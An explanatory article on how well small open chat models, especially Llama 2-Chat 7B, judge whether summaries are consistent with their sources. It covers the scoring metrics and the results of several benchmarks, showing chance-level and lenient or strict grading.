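# Small open chat models as evaluators: why Llama 2-Chat 7B accepts inconsistent summaries

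## The task: checking a summary against its source

Small open chat models are language models with a few billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone can run the models on their own hardware. Many teams use them as graders, which are language models that judge a text. Graders often check whether a machine-written summary contains only what its source document supports. Llama 2-Chat 7B, a small open chat model from 2023, scored close to chance at this task.

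Summaries need checking because the systems that write them make mistakes. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) cited studies that found errors in up to 30% of the summaries that the models of the day wrote in their own words. Later systems improved but still made errors. In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023), annotators found factual inconsistencies in 17.8% of the summaries ChatGPT wrote of documents from five fields.

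### What makes a summary consistent

A summary is consistent if the source document states or implies everything in it. *TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to each sentence and counts the whole summary as inconsistent if any sentence fails. Fact checking compares a statement with everything people know, but a consistency check, as Kryściński and colleagues point out, compares it with one document that may itself be wrong. A summary that repeats a newspaper's mistake is therefore consistent, and correcting the mistake from outside knowledge would make it inconsistent.

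Take this invented passage as the source:

> The Harwick town council voted 7 to 2 on Tuesday to close the Mill Road bridge to lorries. Engineers had found cracks in two of the bridge's supports in March. Lorries will use the Kiln Lane bridge instead, while cars and buses may still cross at Mill Road.

A consistent summary would be: "Harwick's council voted to bar lorries from the Mill Road bridge, where engineers had found cracks in two supports." It could add that most councillors backed the ban. The passage never uses those words, but a vote of 7 to 2 implies them. Small changes are enough to make the summary inconsistent:

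| Error | Altered summary | Conflict with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped entity | Harwick's council voted to bar lorries from the **Kiln Lane** bridge, where engineers had found cracks in two supports. | Kiln Lane is the diversion route |
| Changed number | Harwick's council voted to bar lorries from the Mill Road bridge, where engineers had found cracks in **five** supports. | The source gives two |
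| Inserted negation | Harwick's council voted **not** to bar lorries from the Mill Road bridge, where engineers had found cracks in two supports. | The vote went the other way |
| Added fact | Harwick's council voted to bar lorries from the Mill Road bridge, where engineers had found cracks in two supports. **Repairs will begin next spring.** | The source does not mention repairs |

The wrong number changes one word in nineteen, and the wrong bridge is a name that appears in the source, so a grader that relied on shared vocabulary would barely detect either error. The sentence about repairs contradicts nothing in the source and may be true, but it still fails because the source neither states nor implies it.

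Summarisers also make such errors unprompted. In an example from Kryściński and colleagues, a news story dated the video game "Space Invaders" to the late 1970s, and a model changed this to 1970. Researchers also plant errors. To build a test set called SummEdits, Laban and colleagues had ChatGPT make small edits to summaries that annotators had already verified. Of the inconsistent edited summaries, 78% had an altered entity or phrase, 48% a word replaced by its opposite, 22% an added fact and 18% a negation. The shares add up to more than 100% because one summary can contain several errors. The mix reflects how ChatGPT edits more than the errors summarisers generally make. Tang and colleagues studied unedited summaries of interviews and council meetings and found subtler faults as well. One summary presented a speaker's opinion as fact, and another turned planned job cuts of 30,000, 30,000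 and 40,000 at three carmakers into a combined 300,000.

People find the strict rule hard to follow. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) describes the rule as taking the minimum. Each supported sentence gets a 1, each unsupported sentence gets a 0, and the summary gets the lowest mark. A three-sentence summary with one error therefore scores 0, although its average is 0.67. The researchers had five open models mark single sentences in four widely used test sets, then compared the marks with the one label that human annotators had given each whole summary. On two of the sets, the human labels followed the average more closely than the minimum for all five models; on the other two, they did so for three of the five. Annotators had tended to accept summaries that were mostly right, though model errors could explain part of the pattern. To check this, a reviewer reread sentences that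 all five models had flagged in summaries with a passing label, and confirmed between 50% and 89% of them as unsupported, depending on the test set. The samples were small, at 10 to 28 sentences. A grader's score on such a set therefore partly measures how well it reproduces human leniency.

### Llama 2-Chat 7B and the case for small graders

Meta (2023) announced the Llama 2 family on 18 July 2023 and made it free for research and commercial use. The chat versions have 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters, and Llama 2-Chat 7B is the smallest. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained them. Meta first pretrained the model on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public text, adjusting its parameters to predict each next token. A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably follow requests. Meta then trained it on 27,540 pairs of a request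 and a good answer to produce an instruction-tuned model.

The last step was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators wrote a request, saw two answers and chose the better one, judging by helpfulness or by safety. Meta used more than 1.4 million such comparisons to train two reward models, which give answers numerical scores. Meta then had the 70-billion-parameter model write several answers to each request, kept the one with the highest score and trained the model on it. The smaller chat models were trained on the same selected answers, and Touvron and colleagues left the effects of this for later study.

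Llama 2-Chat 7B can process about 4,000 tokens at a time, including the source, the summary, the instructions and the reply. Tang and colleagues chose documents of 800 to 1,200 words partly so that every model they tested could process them whole. Llama 2-Chat 7B's pretraining data ends in September 2022, according to Microsoft's catalogue page *Llama 2 7b chat*, but a consistency check needs no later knowledge because everything needed for the verdict is in the prompt.

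Grading with language models spread in the same year. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was motivated by the slowness and expense of human evaluation. It showed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Because that result concerned a large proprietary model and a question of taste, it does not show whether a model with 7 billion parameters can reliably find a wrong number.

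The attraction of small models is practical. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, write the bill for a proprietary grader as

total cost = N × (α × input tokens + β × output tokens)

where N is the number of texts and α and β are the prices per token. In consistency checking the input term dominates, because every prompt carries a whole source document while the reply may be one word. Laddha and colleagues add that proprietary graders require users to send their data off the premises, respond with a delay, and can change without notice when the provider updates the model. The last point undermines reproducibility, since a score from March may not be comparable with a score from June. A model on one's own disk stays the same.

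These motives still guide choices in 2026, with newer models. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) chose Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, because repeated calls to a proprietary model are expensive and hard to reproduce. It first checked that Qwen3-32B's rankings closely matched those of two other strong graders. *From Text to Voice* (2026) tested Qwen3 models of several sizes for organisations that cannot send customer data to outside providers.

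Small models have also improved since Llama 2. Laddha and colleagues tested 16 of them, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on deciding whether an answer to a maths, science or general reasoning question was correct. Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) reached 89.55% accuracy and Qwen3-4B (4 billion) reached 87.81%. However, the graders were given the correct answer and often needed only to compare two final results, which is a different task from finding the one detail in a summary that a long source document does not support.

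### The prompt and the verdict

In the usual set-up the grader receives both texts and a question with two possible answers. A typical prompt reads:

> Does the article support every statement in the summary?
>
> Article: [text of the source]
>
> Summary: [text of the summary]
>
> Answer "Yes" or "No".

*ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (Luo, Xie and Ananiadou, 2023) used a prompt on this pattern and a second one that asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The grader's label, consistent or inconsistent, is its verdict, and the reasons it writes are its justification. ChatGPT sometimes called a summary "partially consistent" or "mostly consistent" instead, which Luo and colleagues counted as a rejection, following the strict rule. The format is still in use. *Thomson* (2026) includes two yes-or-no consistency tests, CoGenSumm and XSumFaith,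 among its evaluations of current models.

### Scoring a grader

To score a grader, researchers run it on summaries whose correct labels they already have. Each verdict falls into one of four cells.

| | Consistent summary | Inconsistent summary |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader passes it** | correct acceptance | false acceptance |
| **Grader rejects it** | false rejection | correct rejection |

The correct acceptance rate is the share of consistent summaries that the grader passes. The false acceptance rate is the share of inconsistent summaries that it passes. Two summary figures follow from them:

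balanced accuracy = ½ × [correct acceptance rate + (1 − false acceptance rate)]

J = correct acceptance rate − false acceptance rate

Twice the balanced accuracy equals the correct acceptance rate plus 1 minus the false acceptance rate, which is J + 1. So J = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, and the two measures always rank graders in the same order. J measures discrimination, which is how much the verdict depends on the quality of the summary. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. If J is negative, the verdicts would be more useful reversed.

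*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical reason to care about J. Suppose a team uses a grader to compare two summarisers, one of which writes consistent summaries 90% of the time and the other 60%. If the grader accepts 90% of consistent summaries and 70% of inconsistent ones, it passes 88% of the first system's output and 82% of the second's. The real gap of 30 percentage points shrinks to 6, which is 30 multiplied by the grader's J of 0.2. At a J of 0, the two systems would look equally good.

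Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can hide such a failure. If 80 of 100 summaries are consistent and a grader accepts all 100, its accuracy is 80%. But its correct and false acceptance rates are both 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 50% and its J is 0. The table compares this grader with four others on the same 100 summaries, with the coin's results given as averages.

| Grader | Consistent summaries passed (of 80) | Inconsistent summaries passed (of 20) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | J |
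|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 80 | 20 | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 20% | 50% | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 40 | 10 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Weak and lenient | 76 | 15 | 81% | 60% | 0.2 |
| Weak and strict | 36 | 5 | 51% | 60% | 0.2 |

Published test sets are often more lopsided than this. In the six that Luo and colleagues list, the share of consistent summaries ranges from 6.6% to 90.6%. A grader that passed every summary would score 6.6% accuracy on one set and 90.6% on another, so they report balanced accuracy. *Thomson* still reports plain accuracy. Only about a tenth of the summaries in XSumFaith, one of its two tests, are consistent, so a model that always answered "No" would score about 90%. High accuracies in *SLMJury* can mislead for the same reason. In one of its test sets, a collection of school maths problems, the two models whose answers the graders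 marked had solved 95% and 82% of the problems, so a grader that approved every answer would have been right about 89% of the time.

Balanced accuracy removes this distortion, but it merges two kinds of error into one number. The first three graders in the table all score 50%, though one accepts every faulty summary and another accepts none. The last two both score 60%, yet the lenient one accepts 15 of the 20 faulty summaries, while the strict one accepts 5 but also rejects 44 good ones. To tell whether a grader is lenient, one has to look at the correct acceptance rate and the false acceptance rate separately.

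## What Llama 2-Chat 7B scored

Four tests from 2023 and 2024 measured whether a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters could tell consistent summaries from inconsistent ones, and it failed all four. In three, it judged one summary at a time and scored within half a percentage point of the 50% expected from guessing. In the fourth, it had to pick the better of two summaries and nearly always picked the second. These results show that the model could not discriminate between them, but they don't show that it was lenient. Only one study makes it possible to separate the model's wrong acceptances from its wrong rejections. That study used chatbot replies instead of summaries, and the model rejected almost all of them.

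### SummEdits

Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) built SummEdits, the test set of small planted errors, from documents and summaries of ten kinds: news, podcasts, US bills, chat messages, Shakespeare scenes, scientific abstracts, meetings, company earnings calls, sales calls and sales emails. An annotator read each document and discarded any flawed summary, which left 58% of the summaries. GPT-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, wrote many slightly altered versions of each remaining summary. The same annotator labelled every version consistent, inconsistent or borderline, and the researchers dropped the borderline cases. The final set has 6,348 summaries, of which 37% are consistent.

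In one original summary, European Commission staff were "forced" to delete TikTok from their work devices. Changing "forced" to "instructed" kept the summary consistent, while changing it to "not required" made it inconsistent. The average edit inserted 3.6 words and deleted 3.5, with almost no difference between consistent and inconsistent summaries, so a grader could not tell them apart by how much the text had changed. The labels are also unusually reliable. More than one annotator labelled 1,419 of the summaries, and their agreement was 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

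Every language model received the same prompt, with no worked examples. Llama 2 7B scored 50.4% balanced accuracy, Llama 2 13B scored 58.4%, GPT-4 scored 82.4%, and people scored an estimated 90.9%. GPT-4's score rose to 88.9% when the document also included the verified original summary. Much of the difficulty is therefore in finding the part of a long text that is relevant to each detail.

Salesforce's *Factual Consistency in Summarization* (2023), the code repository for the test, breaks the scores down by type of document. Llama 2 7B scored exactly 50 on six of the ten types, and its best result was 51.4, on earnings calls. A grader that gives every summary the same verdict scores exactly 50. Even in the largest of the six groups, the US bills, which has about 492 inconsistent summaries, a different verdict on just one of them would have moved the score by 100 ÷ (2 × 492), or 0.1 points.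 A grader could also score 50 by passing equal shares of consistent and inconsistent summaries, but this is unlikely to happen six times. The model almost certainly gave one verdict throughout each of these groups, though we can't tell from the scores which verdict it was.

It is also unclear which version of the model produced them. The repository lists only "Llama2-7b", and the paper's appendix on model access does not include Llama 2. If Laban and colleagues used the pretrained model, which was not trained to follow requests, a constant verdict would be unsurprising and little evidence about the chat version. The other three tests name the chat version.

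### News summaries with a yes-or-no question

The test closest to ordinary use is in *Factual Consistency Evaluation of Summarisation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Luo, Xie and Ananiadou, 2024), which evaluated Llama 2-Chat 7B on AggreFact. AggreFact combines nine older sets of news summaries with human labels, and its test portion has 4,586 summaries. The prompt was the usual yes-or-no question, with "yes" meaning that the summary was consistent.

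The model reached 50.4% balanced accuracy when asked directly. On a set of this size, random guessing would often miss 50% by more than that, so the extra 0.4 points are no evidence of skill. When prompted to reason step by step before answering, the model scored 50.2%. Its scores for the direct question ranged from 46.1% to 52.3% across the six parts of AggreFact. The lowest came from a part with only about 29 consistent summaries, where a few verdicts can shift the result by several points.

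Some AggreFact labels are wrong. In one portion of the dataset, Laban and colleagues had an annotator review 101 summaries that GPT-4 had rejected but humans had labeled consistent. GPT-4 had found at least one real inconsistency in 80 of them, so at least 6% of the labels in that portion were wrong. Such errors lower every grader's score, but they cannot explain why Llama 2-Chat 7B scored at chance, because ChatGPT reached 69.0% on the same test set. The number of parameters isn't the whole explanation either, because the pretrained Llama 2 7B scored 60.3% after Luo, Xie and Ananiadou trained it on examples of a related task.

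### HaluEval's summaries

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could recognise hallucinations, meaning content that conflicts with a source or cannot be verified from available information. Its summary test used 10,000 news articles with their existing summaries, and ChatGPT wrote a faulty counterpart to each summary. To make the errors hard to spot, ChatGPT produced two candidates by different methods and selected the more plausible one. Each grader saw one summary per article, chosen at random from the correct and faulty versions. About half the summaries were therefore faulty, so plain accuracy is a fair measure here.

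Llama 2-Chat 7B scored 49.55%. The test was hard for stronger models too, and ChatGPT reached only 58.53% on errors it had written itself. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran the same summaries through Llama 2-Chat 7B again in *HalluDial* and obtained 49.46%. They also reported a macro F1 score, which averages a measure of success on faulty summaries with the same measure on correct ones. A grader that always gives the same verdict on a balanced set succeeds on only one class, so its macro F1 is about 33.3. Llama 2-Chat 7B's was 33.1, so it must have given nearly every summary the same verdict, as it did in SummEdits.

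HaluEval's labels are less trustworthy than those of SummEdits because people did not check each generated summary, and one of the worked examples in the grading prompt is debatable. In that example, the article is about a chameleon found in a Cardiff park, and the summary labelled as faulty says its owners had abandoned and neglected it. An animal welfare charity in the article calls the chameleon an abandoned and neglected pet, but an inspector says only that its owners may have released it. A strict reader would reject the summary because of that uncertainty, though a reasonable person might accept it.

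The set also contains clues that have nothing to do with consistency. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation*, Quevedo, Rivas and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2-Chat 7B each article and summary and, instead of asking for a verdict, recorded the probability the model assigned to each token of the summary. They calculated four numbers from these probabilities, including the lowest and the average, and trained a small classifier on them using a tenth of the data. On the rest, the classifier identified faulty summaries with 67% accuracy.

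The classifiers may have learned to recognise ChatGPT's style, because ChatGPT wrote the faulty summaries and not the correct ones. Nobody can check consistency without the source, yet when Quevedo and colleagues left out the articles, the classifiers' accuracy rose to 77%, and with another model's probabilities it reached 99%. The classifiers' results are therefore weak evidence that Llama 2-Chat 7B registers errors which its verdicts do not reflect. Those verdicts were at chance even though the same clues were available.

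### Choosing between two summaries

A grader that gives every summary the same verdict may still be able to tell which of two summaries is better. Forcing it to choose tests this. *Llama 2 is about as factually accurate as GPT-4 for summaries* (Kadous, 2023) used this test on 373 sentences from news reports, each paired with one correct and one incorrect summary. One sentence described tension between two rivals for the ear of the politician Ed Miliband, and its incorrect summary placed the tension "between miliband's ear".

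The prompt called for a single letter, A or B, to indicate the more consistent summary. Llama 2-Chat 7B and 13B did not follow this format, and rewording the prompt did not help. Kadous therefore used the 70-billion-parameter chat model to extract the choices from their replies, then checked the first 100 extractions and found no mistakes.

Llama 2-Chat 7B judged each pair of summaries twice, with the order reversed the second time. A pair counted as correct only if the model chose the right summary both times. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right, but the model got 5.9%, or 22 pairs. It chose B both times for 328 pairs and A both times for one. On the remaining 22 pairs, it was either wrong both times or gave a reply with no clear choice. The model chose by position for most pairs, and the rest show no clear preference for the correct summary.

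Kadous published the test, whose headline refers to the 70-billion-parameter version, on the blog of Anyscale. The company sold access to Llama 2 models, so it had no commercial reason to exaggerate the smallest model's failure. The task was also easier than ordinary consistency checking, because the source was one sentence and one of the two summaries was certain to be wrong.

The table shows the results of the four tests as percentages. The HaluEval row uses figures from the rerun for the two Llama models and from the original test for GPT-3.5.

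| Test | Chance | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEdits | 50 | 50.4 | 58.4 | 71.3 |
| AggreFact | 50 | 50.4 | 52.2 | 69.0 |
| HaluEval summaries | 50 | 49.5 | 54.4 | 58.5 |
| Kadous's pairs, right in both orders | 25 | 5.9 | 58.7 | 67.0 |

The 13-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one in every row, but increasing the size further did not reliably help. The 70-billion-parameter chat model got 81.8% of Kadous's pairs right, close to GPT-4's 85.5%, but scored 54.4% on AggreFact and 49.5% on HaluEval's summaries. Evidently, a model that is good at choosing between two short sentences is not necessarily good at judging one summary against a whole article.

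All the models in the table are from 2023 or earlier. *SummExecEdit* (2024), a test built from edited summaries, reported 54.1% accuracy for Mistral-7B, another small open model from 2023. In 2026, Laddha and colleagues reported higher scores for newer small models, but on a different task, so those scores cannot be compared with the ones in this table.

### What the 20.46% score means

Li and colleagues also tested the models on 5,000 answers that ChatGPT had given to general requests. The models had to reply "Yes" if an answer contained a hallucination and "No" if it did not. They had no source document, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training. Human annotators had found hallucinations in 977 of the answers, or 19.54%. Llama 2-Chat 7B's accuracy was 20.46%.

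Of the 5,000 answers, 4,023 were clean, so a grader that passed every answer would have scored 80.46%, and one that flagged every answer would have scored 19.54%. Llama 2-Chat 7B's score corresponds to 1,023 correct verdicts, just 46 more than flagging everything would give. It therefore passed at most 1,023 clean answers and failed to pass at least 3,000 (75%), which shows that it was not accepting answers indiscriminately on this part of the test.

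The same arithmetic gives reason to doubt the high scores. Two older OpenAI models, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, scored about 80.4%, almost exactly what a grader would get by passing everything. Their 60-point lead over Llama 2-Chat 7B could come entirely from a tendency to give the opposite answer.

Unreadable replies may also explain the low score. Li and colleagues do not explain in the paper how they scored a reply that was neither "Yes" nor "No", but one result suggests they counted it as wrong. Alpaca, another 7-billion-parameter model, scored 6.68% on a part of the test where half the items were faulty. To score that low with readable answers, it would have had to tell faulty items from sound ones and then give the opposite answer almost every time. It is far more likely that most of its replies were unusable.

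Some of Llama 2-Chat 7B's failures on the general answers may have the same cause, but unreadable replies must have been rare on the summaries. If unreadable replies counted as wrong, a grader at chance would score 50% multiplied by the share of its replies that were readable. A score of 49.55% therefore implies that nearly all the replies were readable.

### The one test that separates the errors

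*HalluDial*, the study that reran HaluEval's summaries, was mainly about replies in conversations. It shows more directly which verdict Llama 2-Chat 7B gave. Each item has a passage of background knowledge, a conversation and a chatbot's next reply. Under the same strict rule as for consistent summaries, the grader had to answer "Yes" if the reply contradicted the passage or contained anything that the passage and conversation could not verify, and "No" otherwise. In one group, chatbots wrote the replies normally and GPT-4 labelled them. In a second group, GPT-4 planted errors in two of every three replies.

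Llama 2-Chat 7B's accuracy followed the share of faulty replies almost exactly:

| Replies | Faulty replies in the full dataset | Accuracy of Llama 2-Chat 7B on the test portion |
|---|---|---|
| Written normally | 23.65% | 23.81% |
| With planted errors | 66.67% | 66.84% |
| All | 39.78% | 39.95% |

Accuracy behaves this way when a grader calls everything faulty, because it is then right about the faulty replies and wrong about all the others. The published scores make it possible to estimate both error rates. Llama 2-Chat 7B's F1 score on clean replies was 0.12%. F1 combines precision, which is here the share of the grader's passes that were deserved, with recall, the share of clean replies that it passed:

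F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

When recall is very small compared with precision, F1 is about twice the recall. The model therefore passed about 0.06% of the clean replies, which is its correct acceptance rate. Its average recall over the two classes was 49.94%, so its recall on faulty replies was 2 × 49.94 − 0.06, or about 99.8%, and its false acceptance rate was about 0.2%. J is therefore about −0.001. The model accepted very few faulty replies only because it rejected almost every reply.

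GPT-4's labels must contain some mistakes, but these could not have created the pattern, because a verdict that hardly ever changes is uninformative whatever the labels are. It is harder to rule out that unclear replies were counted as "Yes" by default, since Luo, Shen and colleagues report the rate of invalid replies only for a separate experiment. On the conversation part of HaluEval, the model's F1 score for clean replies was again close to zero, at 0.02%.

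### The missing false acceptance rate

None of these studies reports Llama 2-Chat 7B's false acceptance rate on summaries. The published scores show that it failed to distinguish consistent summaries from faulty ones, but its acceptance of the faulty ones is an inference. How many it accepted probably depended on how the question was worded. The model answered "Yes" to almost everything when "Yes" meant that a text was faulty. If it did the same with the AggreFact prompt, where "yes" meant that a summary was consistent, it passed nearly every faulty summary. But Luo, Xie and Ananiadou give only its balanced accuracy, which would be the same if it had rejected every summary.

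A balanced accuracy of 50.4% means a J of 0.008, so the false acceptance rate is only 0.8 percentage points below the correct acceptance rate. Teams usually want a grader that passes most good work, but if a prompt led this model to pass 90% of consistent summaries, it would also pass about 89% of inconsistent ones. A prompt that made it reject most inconsistent summaries would also make it reject most consistent ones. *SummExecEdit* showed directly that another small model, Mistral-7B, accepted most inconsistent summaries, detecting only 10.7% of them.

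There is even less evidence about the model's justifications. The only Llama 2 reply that Kadous quotes in full came from the 70-billion-parameter model, which chose a summary and defended its choice over several sentences. Luo, Shen and colleagues compared each grader's explanations for 3,200 of their chatbot replies with reference explanations. On a word-overlap scale from 0 to 100, Llama 2-Chat 7B scored 6.4 and a GPT-4 model from late 2023 scored 72.4. The low score may partly result from the model's wrong verdicts. If the model also flagged nearly every reply in this experiment, it would have explained errors in clean replies, where the reference had no error to explain.

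## Which way small graders err

Studies that report false acceptances and false rejections separately find that most language models, large and small, are more prone to false acceptances. Some small models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, are more prone to false rejections when they check a text against a source.

### Planted errors in news summaries

Before building SummEdits, Laban and colleagues tried 17 language models on 150 one-sentence summaries of news articles, picked by hand from Kryściński and colleagues' FactCC dataset. Twenty-five summaries were correct. The other 125 contained a planted error, with 25 summaries for each of five kinds: a wrong date, name, number or pronoun, or an added negation. For example, one summary referred to the television judge Mary Berry as "he".

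The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for five of the models, all from 2023, averaged over several prompts. The third column is the false acceptance rate, which is 100 minus the average of the five error columns.

| Grader | Correct summaries | False acceptance rate | Date | Name | Negation | Number | Pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 88.8 | 87.2 | 10.4 | 13.6 | 14.4 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
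| Dolly-v2-12B | 93.6 | 92.5 | 3.2 | 11.2 | 10.4 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| MPT-7B-Chat | 72.0 | 58.2 | 36.0 | 41.6 | 52.8 | 38.4 | 40.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 68.8 | 37.8 | 59.2 | 63.2 | 74.4 | 65.6 | 48.8 |
| GPT-4 | 86.1 | 21.6 | 74.9 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 84.3 | 74.1 |

LLaMA-13B (the predecessor of Llama 2) and Dolly-v2-12B (an instruction-tuned model from Databricks) scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on correct summaries, but they passed faulty summaries almost as often as correct ones. Their J is below 0.02, compared with 0.14 for MPT-7B-Chat, 0.31 for Vicuna-13B and 0.65 for GPT-4. A test using only good summaries would have shown LLaMA-13B getting about nine in ten right, but not whether it could find an error.

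Sixteen of the 17 models passed faulty summaries at a higher rate than they rejected correct ones. The exception was Anthropic's Claude 1.3, which rejected 28% of the correct summaries and passed 16% of the faulty ones. There were only 25 correct summaries, so for any one prompt a single verdict changes a model's score on them by 4 percentage points, and small differences in those scores mean little. The gap between false acceptance rates of 22% and 87%, measured on 125 faulty summaries, is far too large to be due to chance.

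The test can't show whether the weak models were lenient, passing summaries when in doubt, or were biased toward answering "Yes" to any question. They had to answer "Yes" for a consistent summary and "No" for an inconsistent one, so either tendency would produce the same figures.

### Equal accuracy, opposite errors

Two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, had almost the same accuracy on *SummExecEdit* (54.1% and 53.7%), but Mistral-7B caught 10.7% of the faulty summaries and Llama 3.1 8B caught 87.2%.

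The accuracy figure covers all 4,241 summaries, of which 2,121 are faulty and 2,120 consistent. The share caught covers only the faulty ones. Together, these figures give the share of consistent summaries each model accepted, which the study does not report. Mistral-7B gave about 0.541 × 4,241 = 2,294 correct verdicts. About 0.107 × 2,121 = 227 of these were on faulty summaries, so the other 2,067 were on consistent ones. The same calculation for Llama 3.1 8B gives about 428 consistent summaries accepted.

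| Grader | Accuracy | Consistent summaries passed | Faulty summaries passed | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 54.1% | 97.5% | 89.3% | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.7% | 20.2% | 12.8% | 0.07 |

Mistral-7B passed nearly all summaries and Llama 3.1 8B rejected most of them, and neither model's verdicts depended much on whether the summary was faulty. Suppose a team has 100 summaries, 20 of them faulty, and keeps only those that the grader passes. With Mistral-7B it would keep about 96, of which 18 would be faulty, so the share of faulty summaries would fall only from 20% to 19%. With Llama 3.1 8B it would keep about 19, of which 2 or 3 would be faulty, so the share would fall to 14%, but the team would lose 64 of the 80 good summaries.

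Both models were given the same prompt, which asked for "yes" if the summary was consistent, or "no" and an explanation if not. Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" for most summaries, so it showed no bias toward "yes" here. Its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, was also strict, but less so. By the same calculation, it passed 38% of the consistent summaries and 27% of the inconsistent ones.

Some of the summaries labelled inconsistent are probably consistent. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wrote the edits, and when the researchers checked an earlier batch by hand, 6 to 8% of the single-detail edits had left the summary consistent. Mistral-7B was right to accept any such summaries, so its actual false acceptance rate may be a little lower than 89%. Mislabelling cannot explain the difference between the two models, because both judged the same summaries and were scored against the same labels.

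Across the whole study, leniency was more common than strictness. Of the 22 language models, 17 passed faulty summaries at a higher rate than they rejected consistent ones, although for GPT-4o the difference was less than two percentage points. Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo were strict, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was evenly balanced. All the models misjudged the same 65 summaries, 60 of which were faulty. The test somewhat favours leniency, because its designers removed simple changes of date, number or meaning and kept errors that are harder to spot.

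### A model of leniency

In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to separate a grader's skill from its leniency. They had nine language models answer 400 trivia questions, then had 11 models, five of which had also answered them, mark the answers. Each grader received the question, a list of accepted answers and the model's answer, and had to reply "correct" or "incorrect". This task is much easier than checking a summary, and individual humans agreed with the annotators' majority verdict 98.5% of the time.

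The model assumes that a grader gives the right verdict with probability P_c. Otherwise it guesses, and says "correct" with probability P_+, whatever the answer is worth. A wrong answer then passes only if the grader guesses and the guess is "correct", while a right answer can pass either way:

false acceptance rate = (1 − P_c) × P_+

correct acceptance rate = P_c + (1 − P_c) × P_+

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves P_c, so P_c is the same quantity as J. The remainder, 1 − P_c, equals the false acceptance rate plus the false rejection rate (the share of good answers that the grader rejects). It follows that

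P_+ = false acceptance rate ÷ (false acceptance rate + false rejection rate)

A grader leans towards passing if its P_+ is above 0.5 and towards rejecting if it is below 0.5. The formula works for any grader with a J of 0 or more, because two numbers can always reproduce two error rates, so a good fit isn't evidence that graders guess at random when unsure.

The table applies the model to eight of the graders. The fourth column is (1 − P_c) × P_+. The last column is a lower limit calculated from the marks each grader gave.

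| Grader | P_c | P_+ | Wrong answers passed, according to the model | Wrong answers passed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.38 | 0.87 | 54% | 7% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.63 | 0.75 | 28% | 50% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 6% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 26% | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.63 | 0.74 | 27% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 19% | 9% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 34% | 32% |
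| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9% | 0% |

Llama 2-Chat 7B accepted at least 50% of the wrong answers. Human annotators marked an average of 69.75% of the answers as correct, so 30.25% were wrong. The model marked 84.97% as correct. Even if it accepted every correct answer, the remaining 15.2 percentage points must be wrong answers, and 15.2 ÷ 30.25 is 50%.

For four of the small graders, this minimum is higher than the rate that the published P_c and P_+ imply, so those values can't be right. The clearest case is JudgeLM-7B, a model trained specifically to grade. It gave eight of the nine answering models higher marks than the humans did, although a P_+ of 0.19 would make it strict. The marks are safer evidence because they are simple counts, and they show that JudgeLM-7B wrongly passed more answers than it wrongly rejected.

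They also show that Llama 2-Chat 7B passed at least half of the wrong trivia answers. Its false acceptance rate on summaries is missing, and this is the closest substitute. The options were "correct" and "incorrect", so a yes-bias can't explain the result directly. But in *HalluDial*, where "Yes" meant that a chatbot's reply was faulty, the same model rejected almost every clean reply. A general preference for affirmative words, "correct" as well as "Yes", would account for both results.

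### What lenient graders let through

Graders pass some kinds of wrong answer far more easily than others, so they aren't simply guessing without regard to the answer. Thakur and colleagues sorted the mistakes in 900 answers by hand and checked how often the two strongest graders caught each kind. When an answer named the wrong person or thing, GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of the errors and Llama 3 70B caught 97%. When an answer was incomplete, such as a list of Tudor monarchs with "Edward" and "Mary" instead of "Edward VI" and "Mary I", they caught 34% and 23% respectively. If even strong graders pass answers that are nearly right, a summary with one wrong detail among many right ones is hard for any grader to judge.

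Some graders also passed replies that made no attempt to answer the question. Thakur and colleagues submitted "Yes" as the answer to every question in one test and "Sure" in another. Llama 2-Chat 70B marked many of these replies as correct, although it agreed with humans fairly well on real answers. Most graders did reject an answer that only repeated the question. The researchers suggest that when an answer is unrelated to the question, the grader may grade one of the accepted answers in the prompt instead, but they did not test this. Some graders also made the opposite error and rejected answers copied word for word from the accepted list.

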